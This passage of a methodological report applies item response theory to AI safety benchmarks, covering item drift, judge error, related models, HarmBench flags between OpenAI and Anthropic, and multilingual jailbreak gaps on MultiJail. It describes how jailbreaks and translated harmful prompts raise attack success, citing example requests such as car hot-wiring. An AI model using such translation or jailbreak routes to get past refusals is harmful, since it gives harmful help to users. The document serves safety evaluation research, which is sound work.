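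Suppose a jailbreak prompt has a difficulty of 1 for the 2024 models and −1 for the 2026 models. A 2024 model with an ability of 0 then has a 27% chance of refusing it, and a 2026 model with the same ability has a 73% chance. This could happen if developers trained the newer models against that jailbreak technique. If the newer models had instead become stricter about everything, the difference in refusal rates would be impact, which is a difference in ability.

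Drift that affects every item equally does not show up as differential item functioning, and neither does uniform laxness in the judge. If developers had trained on a whole benchmark, detecting the effect would require anchor items they had not seen, such as unpublished prompts.

Item difficulty will probably drift. *Design*, a textbook chapter from Stanford University, points out that developers respond to whatever evaluators measure. Scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates what AI companies disclose, jumped after its first release because companies had learned which indicators counted. Developers may also train on benchmark items, deliberately or by accident.

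A wrong answer key can cause drift in the opposite direction. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for items where stronger models were less likely to choose the official answer. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong official answer, according to a consensus of strong AI models. Such an item will appear to get harder as models improve.

Some evaluation methods depend on item difficulties staying the same. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) estimates item parameters from one set of models and treats them as fixed when scoring a new model. *Growing Pains* fixes the parameters of old anchor items when adding a new dataset to a benchmark suite. With 100 anchor questions per dataset, it recovers performance on the full suite to within 2–3%. This suggests that any drift in difficulty mostly cancels out in averages, but the difficulties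 of individual items could still have changed a lot.

### What studies of drift have measured

Keao Xu studied drift directly in *Benchmark Drift*, a final project for Stanford University's graduate course *AI Measurement Science* (2026). Xu divided 3,326 models on Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking of open-weight models, into four architecture families and four quarterly cohorts. Xu then adapted the two-parameter model to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of each subtask (a set of similar questions) from the groups' average scores.

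On BBH, a benchmark with 24 varied reasoning subtasks, the difficulty rankings for different model families correlated at 0.95 to 0.98, but the discrimination rankings correlated at only 0.63 to 0.93. On MATH-Hard, whose seven subtasks are all mathematics, difficulty and discrimination were about equally stable. Xu attributes the difference to BBH's wider range of skills, on which model families improve unevenly.

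These correlations compare families, not quarters, so they don't measure how far difficulties moved over time. Subtask averages can also hide drift in single items. BBH has about 240 items per subtask on this leaderboard, so if each item's difficulty shifted randomly by about 1 logit, the subtask's average would shift by only about 1/√240, or 0.06 logits.

Another student on the course, Yiqing Liu, tested individual BBH items from the same leaderboard with the Mantel-Haenszel method. Between Llama and Qwen models, 49% of 1,727 items had large DIF (ETS class C). Subtask difficulties can therefore be almost perfectly stable between model families even when about half of the items have large DIF.

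*The Moving Target*, which is more closely related to safety, followed four lines of open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) through three generations each on five trustworthiness benchmarks. Scores changed between neighbouring generations by much more than an estimate of chance variation, and this held when the analysis left out any one benchmark or line of models. But these changes could be pure impact, with no change in any item's relative difficulty, and four models per generation are too few for an item-level test to check this.

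Missing data can make it impossible to test for drift. Stanford University's figures for LiveCodeBench include no results from older models on the last 175 problems, so there is no earlier difficulty to compare with. None of these studies measures how the difficulty of individual safety items changes between model generations.

### Related models are not independent test-takers

Standard errors are usually calculated as if every model were independent. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and warn of "pseudo-replication". Many entries are fine-tunes (copies with extra training), merges (combinations of several models' weights) or quantizations (copies stored at lower numerical precision) of a small number of base models. Treating them all as independent makes the results look more precise than they are and biases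 them towards the largest model families. The same problem applies to Xu's 3,326 models.

A formula from survey sampling gives the approximate number of independent models that a pool is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of models, m is the number of versions of each parent model, and r is the correlation between versions' results on an item after accounting for ability. Suppose a developer's 21 models are three versions each of seven parents, and r is 0.6. The effective number of models is 21/2.2, or about 9.5, and the standard error of an item's difficulty rises from 0.56 to 0.83 logits. Adding more versions soon stops helping, because each parent can count for at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, independent models.

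Dependence also produces false flags. If both groups in a DIF test have this structure and the analyst ignores it, the true standard error is about 1.5 times the calculated one, so a test set to flag 5% of items without DIF will flag about 19% of them.

Models can be dependent without sharing a parent model. For example, two models trained on the same set of example refusals may fail on the same unusual prompts. Hardy and colleagues found that differences between the contributors who submitted models explained about 9% of the variance relevant to rankings, more than architecture or deployment type did. They caution that the 9% is not a causal effect, because "contributor" is a grouping in the leaderboard's records that mixes training methods with factors such as missing documentation.

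If every model from one developer tends to comply with a certain request, that dependence within the group is the DIF that the analyst wants to find. But if all those models descend from one parent model, the item may have been flagged because of an accident in that parent's training. To tell whether the developer's methods usually produce the same weakness, the analyst needs results from the developer's models with other parents.

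The simplest remedy is to drop near-copies. Land and Bikel chose their 114 models so that no two had results correlating at 0.8 or more. This rule is sensible but rough, since two unrelated strong models will also correlate if they pass the same easy items and fail the same hard ones. A better measure would subtract each model's predicted chance of passing an item from its actual result before calculating the correlations. An analyst who wants to keep every model can instead estimate the error by resampling whole families of related models.

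### Judge error as a source of false DIF

On many safety benchmarks, another AI model judges whether a reply is safe. If the judge makes different errors on different groups' replies, an item can appear to have DIF when the groups behave identically. Stanford University's *Application*, another chapter of the textbook, gives a formula for the effect of judge error on attack success rates. For refusals, it becomes

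observed pass rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

where p is the true share of safe replies, s is the share of safe replies that the judge passes, and f is the share of unsafe replies that it wrongly passes.

Suppose two groups each refuse a request 50% of the time and otherwise comply. The judge passes every refusal, but it also passes 5% of group A's unsafe replies and 25% of group B's. The observed pass rates are

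Group A: 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 52.5%

Group B: 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 62.5%

The odds of a pass are 1.11 for group A and 1.67 for group B, so the odds ratio is about 1.5 even though the two groups behave the same. This is just below the ETS boundary for moderate DIF. The same two error rates have a larger effect on harder items, because the judge has more unsafe replies to misjudge.

| True refusal rate, both groups | Observed, group A | Observed, group B | False odds ratio |
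|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 32.5% | 2.8 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 62.5% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 90.5% | 92.5% | 1.3 |

Matching on the total safety score doesn't remove this problem. The judge's leniency raises group B's total, so matching cancels only the average effect across items. The hardest items will still appear to favour group B, and the easiest will appear to favour group A.

On benchmarks where most models refuse, the judge's errors on safe replies matter more. If both groups truly refuse an item 90% of the time, and the judge wrongly marks 1% of one group's refusals and 10% of the other's as unsafe, the observed refusal rates are 89% and 81%. The odds ratio is 1.9, which is large by ETS standards.

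A judge could plausibly make more errors on some models than on others because models word their replies differently. According to the chapter, some models refuse at length and others tersely, and some produce confused or empty text when an attack disrupts them. The chapter recommends checking the judge's agreement with the correct verdict separately for each model and each method of attack. One overall accuracy figure would hide the problem in the example.

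If people label a sample of replies from each group, the analyst can estimate s and f and solve the formula for the true rate:

p = (observed pass rate − f) / (s − f)

For group B, this gives (0.625 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.5, the correct value. Dividing by 0.75 also makes the sampling error a third larger, and errors in s and f add to it. Fifty labelled unsafe replies per group would usually be enough to reveal a gap as wide as 5% against 25%, but not an error confined to one prompt. To find that, someone has to read the replies.

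Replacing the judge can also look like parameter drift. If an evaluator scores 2024 models with one judge and 2026 models with a more lenient one, some items will seem to have become easier to pass. Rescoring the stored 2024 replies with the new judge would separate the effect of the judge from real drift. The number of attempts must also stay the same. A model with a 1% chance of an unsafe reply passes 99% of the time on a single attempt, but about 61% of the time if it must reply safely on all 50 attempts.

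A pilot study by Emma Beharry, another student project from the Stanford University course, tested a benchmark of four kinds of deception, including falsehood and concealment. Scores from one judge on different kinds of deception correlated more strongly than scores from different judges on the same kind, so the choice of judge influenced the pattern of results more than the kind of deception did.

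Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) apply item response theory to the judges themselves in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. They treat the quality of each reply as the "ability" and each wording of the judge's instructions as an item with its own discrimination and thresholds. They add typing errors, line breaks or synonyms to the instructions and check whether the judge still measures quality consistently. They compare the judge with human ratings only if it passes this check. This is a useful first check, but a perfectly consistent judge can still be more lenient towards one developer's style of reply.

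### The same items in other languages

Translation changes an item while leaving the pool of models the same. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* fitted a separate item response model to each language version of two capability benchmarks. About 100 models answered 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages and 400 MMLU questions in seven. The table shows the average rank correlation of each item parameter between languages. For the mathematics problems, the last column shows the correlation between two random halves of the model pool within one language.

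| Parameter | Mathematics, between languages | MMLU, between languages | Mathematics, between halves of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (Rasch model) | 0.50 | 0.52 | – |
| Guessing | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Discrimination (two-parameter model) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.61 |

The last column helps to show how much of the disagreement between languages comes from noisy estimates. Discriminations agreed far better between halves than between languages, even though each half had only 51 models and the estimates for each language used all 102. Noise therefore can't explain most of the disagreement between languages. An item that separates strong models from weak ones in English may not do so in Japanese.

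Difficulty was the most stable parameter, but its stability depended on which languages were compared. For the mathematics problems, the correlation in difficulty was 0.72 between German and Russian and 0.19 between French and Telugu.

The study also tested individual items for DIF relative to English. For mathematics, it used the 63 problems whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages as anchors and tested the other 187, which were less stable by design. Of those 187 problems, 48% had significant DIF, which is about 36% of all 250. On MMLU, 32% of the tested questions had significant DIF, ranging from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili, and the average shift was 1.50 logits.

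This test covered only difficulty. Discrimination varied so much between languages that the researchers could not find stable anchors for it, and testing each item's guessing parameter would have required many more models. According to an appendix, classical DIF testing is also ill-defined here, because language changes how well a model performs overall. The anchors avoid this problem only if their own difficulty is the same in both languages.

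Science questions on MMLU kept their difficulty order better than other questions did, yet science and mathematics (STEM) had the highest rate of DIF of the six categories, at 45%, compared with 24% for the humanities. Both can be true if STEM questions vary more in difficulty, since large shifts then change their order less.

Model rankings held up well despite this DIF. The researchers used the Rasch model to choose half of the mathematics problems in one language. Scores on that half ranked held-out models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark did in another language, with a typical correlation of 0.95. For MMLU it was 0.88. An evaluator can therefore tolerate many unstable items when only ranking models, but has to check a particular item in each language before interpreting it.

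All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. Larger models might show less DIF if they handle Swahili and Telugu better. Both benchmarks measure capability, where the correct answer stays the same in every language. On a safety item, translation can also change how readily a model recognises a request as harmful.

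## Developer differences on HarmBench items

In October 2026, Stewart and colleagues tested whether OpenAI and Anthropic models of equal ability have different chances of passing the same HarmBench items. They flagged 13 items when they matched the models on a single refusal score, but only one when they matched them separately for each type of prompt. They also found that HarmBench measures more than one ability, which may explain why the two results differ.

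### The prompts, the judges and the models

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) sorts its 400 text prompts into three types. The 200 standard prompts are short, self-contained requests, for example for a program that secretly records keystrokes. The 100 contextual prompts come with background material. One gives the model a voter's profile, including her hobbies and voting history, and asks for a personal email to her claiming that Republicans stuffed ballot boxes. The 100 copyright prompts ask for copyrighted text. The benchmark also divides the prompts into seven subjects, such as cybercrime and misinformation.

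HarmBench was built to compare jailbreaks, but HELM Safety, the leaderboard that supplied the data, gives models the plain prompts (Stanford AIMS Lab, *HarmBench*). Jailbreaks can reverse the order of two models. In *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.913 on plain prompts and GPT-4o mini scored 0.849. With an automated jailbreak added, they scored 0.625 and 0.765. Any developer differences in the HELM data were therefore measured only on plain requests.

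A reply passes only if both AI judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, give it full marks. Kaiyom and colleagues chose these two partly because other candidates sometimes refused to grade harmful text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, graded only 73% of one weak model's HarmBench replies. An OpenAI model therefore helps grade both developers' models, while no Anthropic model does. If GPT-4o is more lenient towards replies worded like its own, some items could appear to have DIF for that reason alone.

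The scoring leaves 398 usable items. The three saturated sets of harmful requests on HELM Safety (AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest) have too few failures on most items to show a difference between developers. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed HELM scores for leading models from six developers. HarmBench still separated these newer models, with scores from 0.40 for Grok-4 to 0.98 for GPT-5, while SimpleSafetyTests scores ranged from 0.92 to 1.00.

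OpenAI's and Anthropic's models average near the top of that range, so HarmBench is also close to saturated for this comparison. Stanford AIMS Lab already labels it that way.

The leaderboard listed 87 models, 81 of which had complete results. The newest, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, date from November 2025, so the analysis covers no models from 2026.

### Whether HarmBench measures one ability

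Stewart and colleagues tested whether the items measure a single ability, as this kind of matching assumes. They hid a fifth of the responses, fitted item response models to the rest and checked how well each model predicted the hidden responses. They did this for five random splits, with 20 starting points for each fit.

They measured accuracy by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the fit gave to the actual outcome. Lower values are better. Predicting HarmBench's average pass rate of 67% for every response would give a log-loss of about 0.63. The last column of the table converts each log-loss to a typical probability, e^(−log-loss).

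| Statistical model | Abilities | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 | 63% |
| Rasch | 1 | 0.330 | 72% |
| Three-parameter | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two-parameter, dimensions found from the data | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| Rasch, one ability per prompt type | 3 | 0.263 | 77% |
| Two-parameter, one ability per prompt type | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |
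| Two-parameter, one ability per subject | 7 | 0.255 | 77% |

The best fit with one ability has a log-loss of 0.322, and the two-parameter fit with one ability per prompt type has a log-loss of 0.258. The two-parameter fit was better in all five splits, whatever the starting point. The two Rasch rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the number of abilities. Their log-loss falls from 0.330 with one ability to 0.263 with one per prompt type.

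Fits whose dimensions were estimated from the data performed worse than those with fixed prompt types, probably because they had more parameters to estimate (at least 1,754, compared with 1,039).

A simpler check supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Stewart and colleagues compared the correlations between items with those in random data and found several common patterns, whereas they expected a single ability to produce only one. But a single ability can produce extra patterns when pass/fail items vary widely in difficulty, because an easy item and a hard item can't correlate strongly.

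The tests show that one ability is too few, but they don't establish the right number. A model with seven abilities predicts slightly better than a model with three, but Stewart and colleagues prefer three because that model needs fewer parameters.

The three abilities are correlated. Refusal on standard prompts correlates at 0.785 with refusal on contextual prompts, so the two share about 62% of their variance. Copyright refusal correlates at 0.603 with contextual refusal and at 0.451 with standard refusal, so it shares only about 20% of its variance with standard refusal.

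This could mean that copyright prompts alone cause the problem. When Stewart and colleagues removed them, separating standard from contextual prompts still improved predictions in all five splits, but only from 0.293 to 0.278. That gain is less than a quarter of the 0.064 gain with all three types, although the comparison is rough because the single-ability fits use different formulas. They caution that the remaining gain does not prove that standard and contextual prompts measure different things.

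A single score for the standard and contextual prompts therefore loses fairly little information, but one for the whole benchmark loses more because two models with the same total can differ considerably on the copyright prompts.

### Copyright prompts and memorisation

Stewart and colleagues suggest that the copyright prompts differ from the other prompts because results on them depend mostly on what a model memorised in training. A model that never memorised a song can't reproduce its lyrics, even if it never refuses a request. A pass would then often reflect missing knowledge instead of safety training, much like a wrong answer on WMDP.

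The original HarmBench paper provides some evidence for this. Mazeika and colleagues scored the copyright replies with a program that checks for the protected text. On the other prompts, they counted any clear attempt as compliance, even if the result was useless, so that a model could not pass by being incompetent. Within a model family, size made no difference to how well models resisted attacks on the other prompts, but the largest models reproduced copyrighted text more often. Mazeika and colleagues suspected that the smaller models were unable to reproduce it.

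HELM Safety doesn't use that program. Its two judges grade replies for harmfulness, so a model that invents plausible lyrics might fail an item it would pass under the original rules. A judge might also rate accurate lyrics as harmless. This makes memorisation a less certain explanation for the HELM results. Developers' policies could explain the separate copyright ability just as well, since a developer might train its models to be strict about weapons and relaxed about song lyrics.

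Rescoring the stored replies with the original program would help decide between these explanations, but Stewart and colleagues did not do this. Another check is to compare models of different sizes within a family, such as the versions of Llama 3.1 in the pool with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. If memorisation matters most, the larger versions should fail more copyright items than the smaller ones, without a similar increase in failures on the other prompts.

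### The flags between OpenAI and Anthropic

For the DIF tests, Stewart and colleagues considered only developers with at least eight models, which left OpenAI (21 models) and Anthropic (11). They describe this minimum as a practical choice, not a validated sample size. They ran the Mantel-Haenszel test with three ability bands, then repeated the analysis using logistic regression.

Both the item-level and the family-wise cutoffs came from 5,000 simulated response matrices without DIF.

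| Models matched on | Items | Flags expected by chance at item level | Mantel-Haenszel, item-level | Mantel-Haenszel, family-wise | Logistic, family-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 398 | 20 | 94 | 13 | 17 |
| Standard prompts | 199 | 10 | 27 | 0 | 2 |
| Contextual prompts | 99 | 5 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Copyright prompts | 100 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

With a single score, the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 94 of the 398 items at the item level, almost five times the number expected by chance. Similarities between related models could account for much of the excess. At the 19% false-flag rate in the earlier example of related models, the test would flag about 75 items without any DIF.

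The true rate is unknown, but both groups contain closely related models. Four of the 11 Anthropic entries are Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, each with and without extended thinking. The 21 OpenAI entries include three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that this clustering may inflate the number of flags.

The developers' models also differ in age. The oldest OpenAI model is a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023, while the oldest Anthropic models date from early 2024. An item that is easier or harder for newer models could therefore appear to differ between developers.

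The 13 family-wise flags are harder to attribute to chance, though the simulated cutoffs also ignore clustering. The counts don't show which developer did better on the flagged items, because both tests rank items by the absolute difference.

Matching within prompt types reduces the family-wise flags to one under Mantel-Haenszel and two under logistic regression. The item-level flags fall less sharply, from 94 to 50, still two and a half times the number expected by chance. Almost all of the remaining excess is among the standard and contextual prompts.

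Matching within each of the seven subjects gives a similar result, except on cybercrime. Of the 67 cybercrime items, the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged two and logistic regression flagged four. Logistic regression also flagged one misinformation item, and neither test flagged anything in the other five subjects.

The cybercrime flags mark particular prompts on which the developers' models differ. They don't show that one developer's models are laxer about cybercrime in general, because matching on cybercrime results removes any general gap. The subject contains both standard and contextual prompts, so the flags could also come from differences in how the developers' models handle those two types. If each subject has its own 5% cutoff, the chance of at least one false flag across the seven subjects is about 30%.

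### Which fit supplied the matching ability

The single-score result may depend on a failed fit. The two-parameter model with one ability predicted hidden responses much worse (0.470) than the Rasch model (0.330), even though it includes the Rasch model as a special case. With a small pool, a more flexible model can predict new data worse, but it should not also fit the training data worse.

The published AIC values make it possible to check. AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood. Subtracting the penalty leaves the misfit on the training data:

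Two-parameter model: 25,806 − 2 × 877 = 24,052

Rasch model: 17,158 − 2 × 479 = 16,200

Lower values are better, so the two-parameter model fits the training data far worse than the Rasch model, which is a special case of it. This means the software did not find the best parameter values. Prior assumptions could explain a small gap, but hardly one this large. Overfitting can't explain it, because the log-loss on the training data is about 0.466, nearly as high as on the hidden responses. Stewart and colleagues note that the Rasch model predicted better in this run but don't give a reason.

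Other researchers have fitted the two-parameter model to HarmBench successfully. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that it fit 296 of the items better than the Rasch model did, by 615 AIC points. Spagliardi and colleagues analyzed HELM's results for 77 models with the same software as Stewart and colleagues. Their ability estimates ranked the models in almost the same order as the pass rates did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97.

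They also let the software take steps ten times as large when searching for the best values, so the search with smaller steps may have stopped before reaching them. Step size can't be the whole explanation, because Stewart and colleagues got a reasonable two-parameter fit once they removed the copyright items.

It is unclear whether the ability estimate used for matching came from the failed fit. Stewart and colleagues describe it only as "the unidimensional HarmBench ability estimate", but they name the two-parameter model as their main one. If they used that model here, the three bands may have grouped models that are not equally strict. The cutoffs may also be wrong, because they were based on matrices simulated from the fitted model.

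The tests within prompt types matched on abilities from the three-ability model, which fitted well. The drop from 13 flags to one could therefore partly reflect the better fit, not just narrower matching.

This would be easy to check by matching the models on the number of items they passed, which ranks them in the same order as the Rasch model, and simulating the cutoffs from the Rasch fit. A Rasch fit is good enough for this. When Stanford AIMS Lab fitted one to the same HELM release and tested it on hidden responses, a randomly chosen pass had a higher predicted probability of passing than a randomly chosen failure 92% of the time.

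The two Rasch rows are enough to provide evidence that HarmBench measures more than one ability, so the failed two-parameter fit does not affect that conclusion. A sound two-parameter fit would probably not close the gap. In the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, moving from the Rasch model to the two-parameter model reduced training log-loss by only about 0.012. A similar gain here would reduce the log-loss from 0.330 to about 0.32, still well above 0.258.

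### Why narrower matching could remove the flags

Stewart and colleagues describe the drop in flags as consistent with an aggregation effect, meaning that the single score combines behaviours on which the developers differ. If one developer's models are 1 logit stricter than the other's on the 100 copyright items and equally strict on the other 298, they are about 0.25 logits stricter on average over the whole benchmark. Matching on the single score subtracts this average, so the copyright items appear to favour the stricter developer by about 0.75 logits and the remaining items the other developer by about 0.25.

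Matching within prompt types removes both apparent gaps. The first developer's models are still 1 logit stricter about copyright, but this real difference now counts as impact rather than differential item functioning.

Stewart and colleagues also note that the narrower abilities come from the items under test, so they can absorb real developer differences, and the loss of flags in their results is not evidence that such differences are absent. There is reason to expect some differences, because Mazeika and colleagues found that attacks succeeded about equally often across subjects on average, but that success rates for individual models varied substantially by subject.

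Stewart and colleagues report the two developers' pass rates only for the whole benchmark. Their pass rates on each prompt type would show how much of the difference between the developers the narrower matching removed.

The family-wise cutoff is also usually lower in the smaller sets, because the largest chance difference is usually smaller when there are fewer items. Under a simple Bonferroni correction, an item would need a gap of 3.84 standard errors to be flagged in a set of 398 items, 3.66 in a set of 199 and 3.48 in a set of 99. The lower cutoff should make items slightly easier to flag, so it can't explain why flags disappear, but it may have helped produce the cybercrime flags.

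Low power is a bigger problem, because with groups this small the test can typically detect only gaps of several logits. Only one item remains flagged, but the test could have missed smaller differences in the other 397, and the 50 item-level flags suggest that some of those items may work differently for the two developers.

### Closed and open-weight models

Stewart and colleagues also compared 48 closed models with 33 open-weight ones. The table shows the gap between each pair of average pass rates in logits.

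| Comparison | Average pass rates | Gap in logits | Item-level flags | Family-wise flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.866 and 0.889 | 0.2 | 94 | 13 |
| Closed and open-weight | 0.776 and 0.507 | 1.2 | 41 | 0 |

Closed models pass far more items, a difference known as impact, but neither test found any family-wise DIF, whether the models were matched on the single score, within prompt types or within subjects. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic models have similar averages but 13 flagged items.

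One reason for the contrast may be that each access group mixes many developers. Nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are in the closed group, where differences between the two can cancel out.

The closed and open-weight models could still differ on some items. These groups are larger than those in the developer comparison, but an item with an average mix of passes and failures would need a gap of about 2.2 logits to be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 398 tests. The 41 item-level flags are about twice the number expected by chance.

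Matching within prompt types leaves 37 of these flags. Sixteen are on the 100 copyright items, where chance would produce about five. The excess may arise because some closed services filter particular texts, or because the two groups memorised different works. Running the original text-matching program on the stored replies would at least show which failures contain real protected text.

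## The same harmful request in different languages

OpenAI and Anthropic models differ in age, training data and much else, so an item flagged for differential functioning between the two developers has many possible causes. Comparing languages instead of developers removes most of these causes, because the same models answer the prompt in both languages. For example, an evaluator can translate an English prompt into Swahili and test whether the models find it harder to refuse in Swahili than expected from their other Swahili results.

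### What the design controls and what it leaves open

A multilingual model can take every language version of a test. Few pupils can take the same test in two languages, so school testing usually has to compare language groups of different people, who also differ in schooling and culture.

Each model also serves as its own control, which makes the comparison more precise. If σ² is the error variance of a prompt's difficulty in each language, and ρ is the correlation between the two errors, then

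variance of the difference = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

When two separate groups of models answer the two versions, ρ is 0. When the same models answer both, a model that is unusually strict about car theft in English will probably be unusually strict about it in Swahili too, so ρ might be 0.7, which would reduce the standard error by 45%.

Testing the same models in both languages doesn't make their ability equal in both. A model may be less strict on every item in Swahili, which is impact (a real difference in ability), so the analysis still has to match on ability.

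Translation can also change the item, so DIF between languages may come from the translation rather than the test-taker. Allalouf (2018) notes that a translated test is generally not psychometrically equivalent to the original, and that revising items with DIF makes DIF-free items more likely. In *Evaluating guidelines for test adaptations*, Sireci, Harter and Ehrlich (2006) used DIF methods to compare translated items after the first translation and again after a more rigorous review four years later.

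In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), attacks on ten frontier models succeeded 35% of the time in English and 44% to 48% of the time in Spanish, German, French and Japanese. Models that scored higher on a knowledge test in a given language resisted attacks better in that language (a correlation of −0.47 with attack success), but the correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers removed each model's and each language's average. General language ability alone therefore doesn't explain the safety differences. Because the prompts were written for particular countries, the data can't separate the effect of the language from that of the country.

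### The MultiJail prompts and the models

The fullest analysis of this kind on safety items is *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026). It uses MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in ten languages from *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Deng and colleagues took 300 English prompts from Anthropic's red-team dialogues and 15 from the GPT-4 report, and had native speakers translate them into nine other languages. They grouped these languages by their share of CommonCrawl, a large archive of web text, and found that GPT-4 was much less safe in the languages with little text there.

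| Languages | Share of CommonCrawl | Unsafe replies from GPT-4 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| English | – | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese | Above 1% | 3.6% |
| Arabic, Korean, Thai | 0.1% to 1% | 4.1% |
| Bengali, Swahili, Javanese | Below 0.1% | 10.2% |

Some of the prompts are not clearly harmful. When the 2026 researchers asked GPT-5.2 to rate the English wording, it rated 45 of the 315 prompts as benign or mostly harmless. One is a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card.

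The 2026 study tested 16 models from five families that the researchers class as closed: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Many are small, cheap versions such as GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers ran each model at up to four settings of sampling randomness, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered each of the 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages, for about 1.9 million replies. GPT-5.2 graded the replies on a five-point rubric, with 0 for invalid replies, and the researchers then reduced the grades to safe or unsafe.

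### The response model, term by term

The study extends the two-parameter model to several groups, with one group per language:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α(θ + δ − β − γ − τ)

P is the chance of a safe reply, and the other terms are as follows.

| Term | Meaning | Differs between |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Safety robustness of the model | Models |
| δ | How much stricter the model is in this language than θ implies | Models and languages |
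| β | Hardness of the prompt | Prompts |
| γ | General difficulty of the language | Languages |
| τ | Prompt-specific gap in this language | Prompts and languages |
| α | Discrimination | Prompts |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all 0 there. τ is a form of DIF. Once the model's ability in the language (θ + δ) and the language's general difficulty (γ) are fixed, a prompt with τ = 0 has the same curve in every language. A positive τ means the translated prompt is harder to refuse than expected.

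Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has θ = 1.3 and a prompt has β = −0.5 and α = 1.5. In Swahili, δ = −0.3 makes this model slightly laxer, but γ = −0.4 makes prompts in general slightly easier to refuse. The last column adds a gap of τ = 1.2.

| | English | Swahili, no gap | Swahili, with gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, θ + δ | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Difficulty, β + γ + τ | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0.3 |
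| α × (ability − difficulty) | 2.70 | 2.85 | 1.05 |
| Chance of a safe reply | 94% | 95% | 74% |

The gap lowers the chance of a safe reply from 95% to 74%. If the model were instead much laxer in Swahili, with δ = −1.3, its chance of replying safely to a prompt with no gap would be 79%. That drop would be impact, and the laxness would also affect the model's other Swahili results.

In log odds, the gap is α × τ, or 1.8 logits, nearly three times the ETS boundary for large DIF. The study's estimated discriminations average 2.72, so even modest values of τ can matter. At that average, the median size of τ, 0.46, produces a gap of about 1.25 logits.

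The equation has no term for a gap that affects only one developer's models. It also gives each prompt the same discrimination in every language, so it can represent only uniform DIF. That assumption is doubtful. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* found that discriminations barely agreed between languages on capability benchmarks, and in the safety study's own logistic regression check, ordinary prompts showed non-uniform DIF in an average of 5.6 of the nine languages.

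### Fixing the zero point with imperfect anchors

The responses alone can't separate γ from τ (the usual zero-point problem), so the researchers held τ near 0 for 40 anchor prompts. For the other 275, they used a horseshoe prior, which pulls small values of τ strongly towards zero but leaves large ones almost unchanged.

Iterative purification left no anchors among the prompts with safe rates between 5% and 95%, because few prompts behave alike in all ten languages. The researchers instead chose the 40 with the least DIF on Lord's chi-square, a test that compares item parameters between groups. Logistic regression confirmed that the anchors have less DIF than the other prompts, with a median chi-square of 20 against 52. But the anchors still show DIF, since their median change in R² was 0.056, against 0.063 for the other prompts, and both are well above the standard 0.035 cut-off.

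The researchers also tested their selection method on simulated data with known gaps. When half the prompts had gaps, balanced between positive and negative, 4% of the chosen anchors were contaminated. When all the gaps were positive, 60% were contaminated, which is worse than choosing at random. With a mixture of gaps modelled on the real estimates, the figure was 27%. The researchers acknowledge that this last result is partly circular, since the estimates already depend on the chosen anchors.

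### Which languages and prompts had large gaps

Overall, English had the highest rate of unsafe replies, the opposite of GPT-4's pattern in 2023. It was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations. The reversal was strongest in Grok models without reasoning, which gave unsafe replies 35% of the time in English and 19% in Bengali. Failure to understand the prompt explains little of the difference. Removing blocked replies and those where Grok had not understood the language changed Grok's unsafe rate by less than one percentage point in each of the four languages checked.

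Individual prompts often showed the opposite pattern. Of the 275 non-anchor prompts, 44% were harder to refuse in Javanese than in English, even after allowing for γ. The share was 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages.

One prompt, on how to hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm, accounts for seven of the nine largest gaps. Its τ is 8.6 in Swahili, 8.2 in Bengali and 7.9 in Thai. The judge marked only 43% of the replies to the Bengali version as safe, but that translation asks how to warm up a car, so a model that answers it has not failed to recognise a request for help with theft.

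This prompt also distorts the results by type of harm. The researchers report that the 100 largest positive gaps cluster in physical harms, with theft highest at an average τ of 4.0. But at least eight of the 18 theft entries are versions of the hot-wiring prompt. Without them, the theft average falls to about 2.1, below most other categories. Language and harm category together explain only 8% of the variation in τ, so the gaps mostly depend on the particular prompt.

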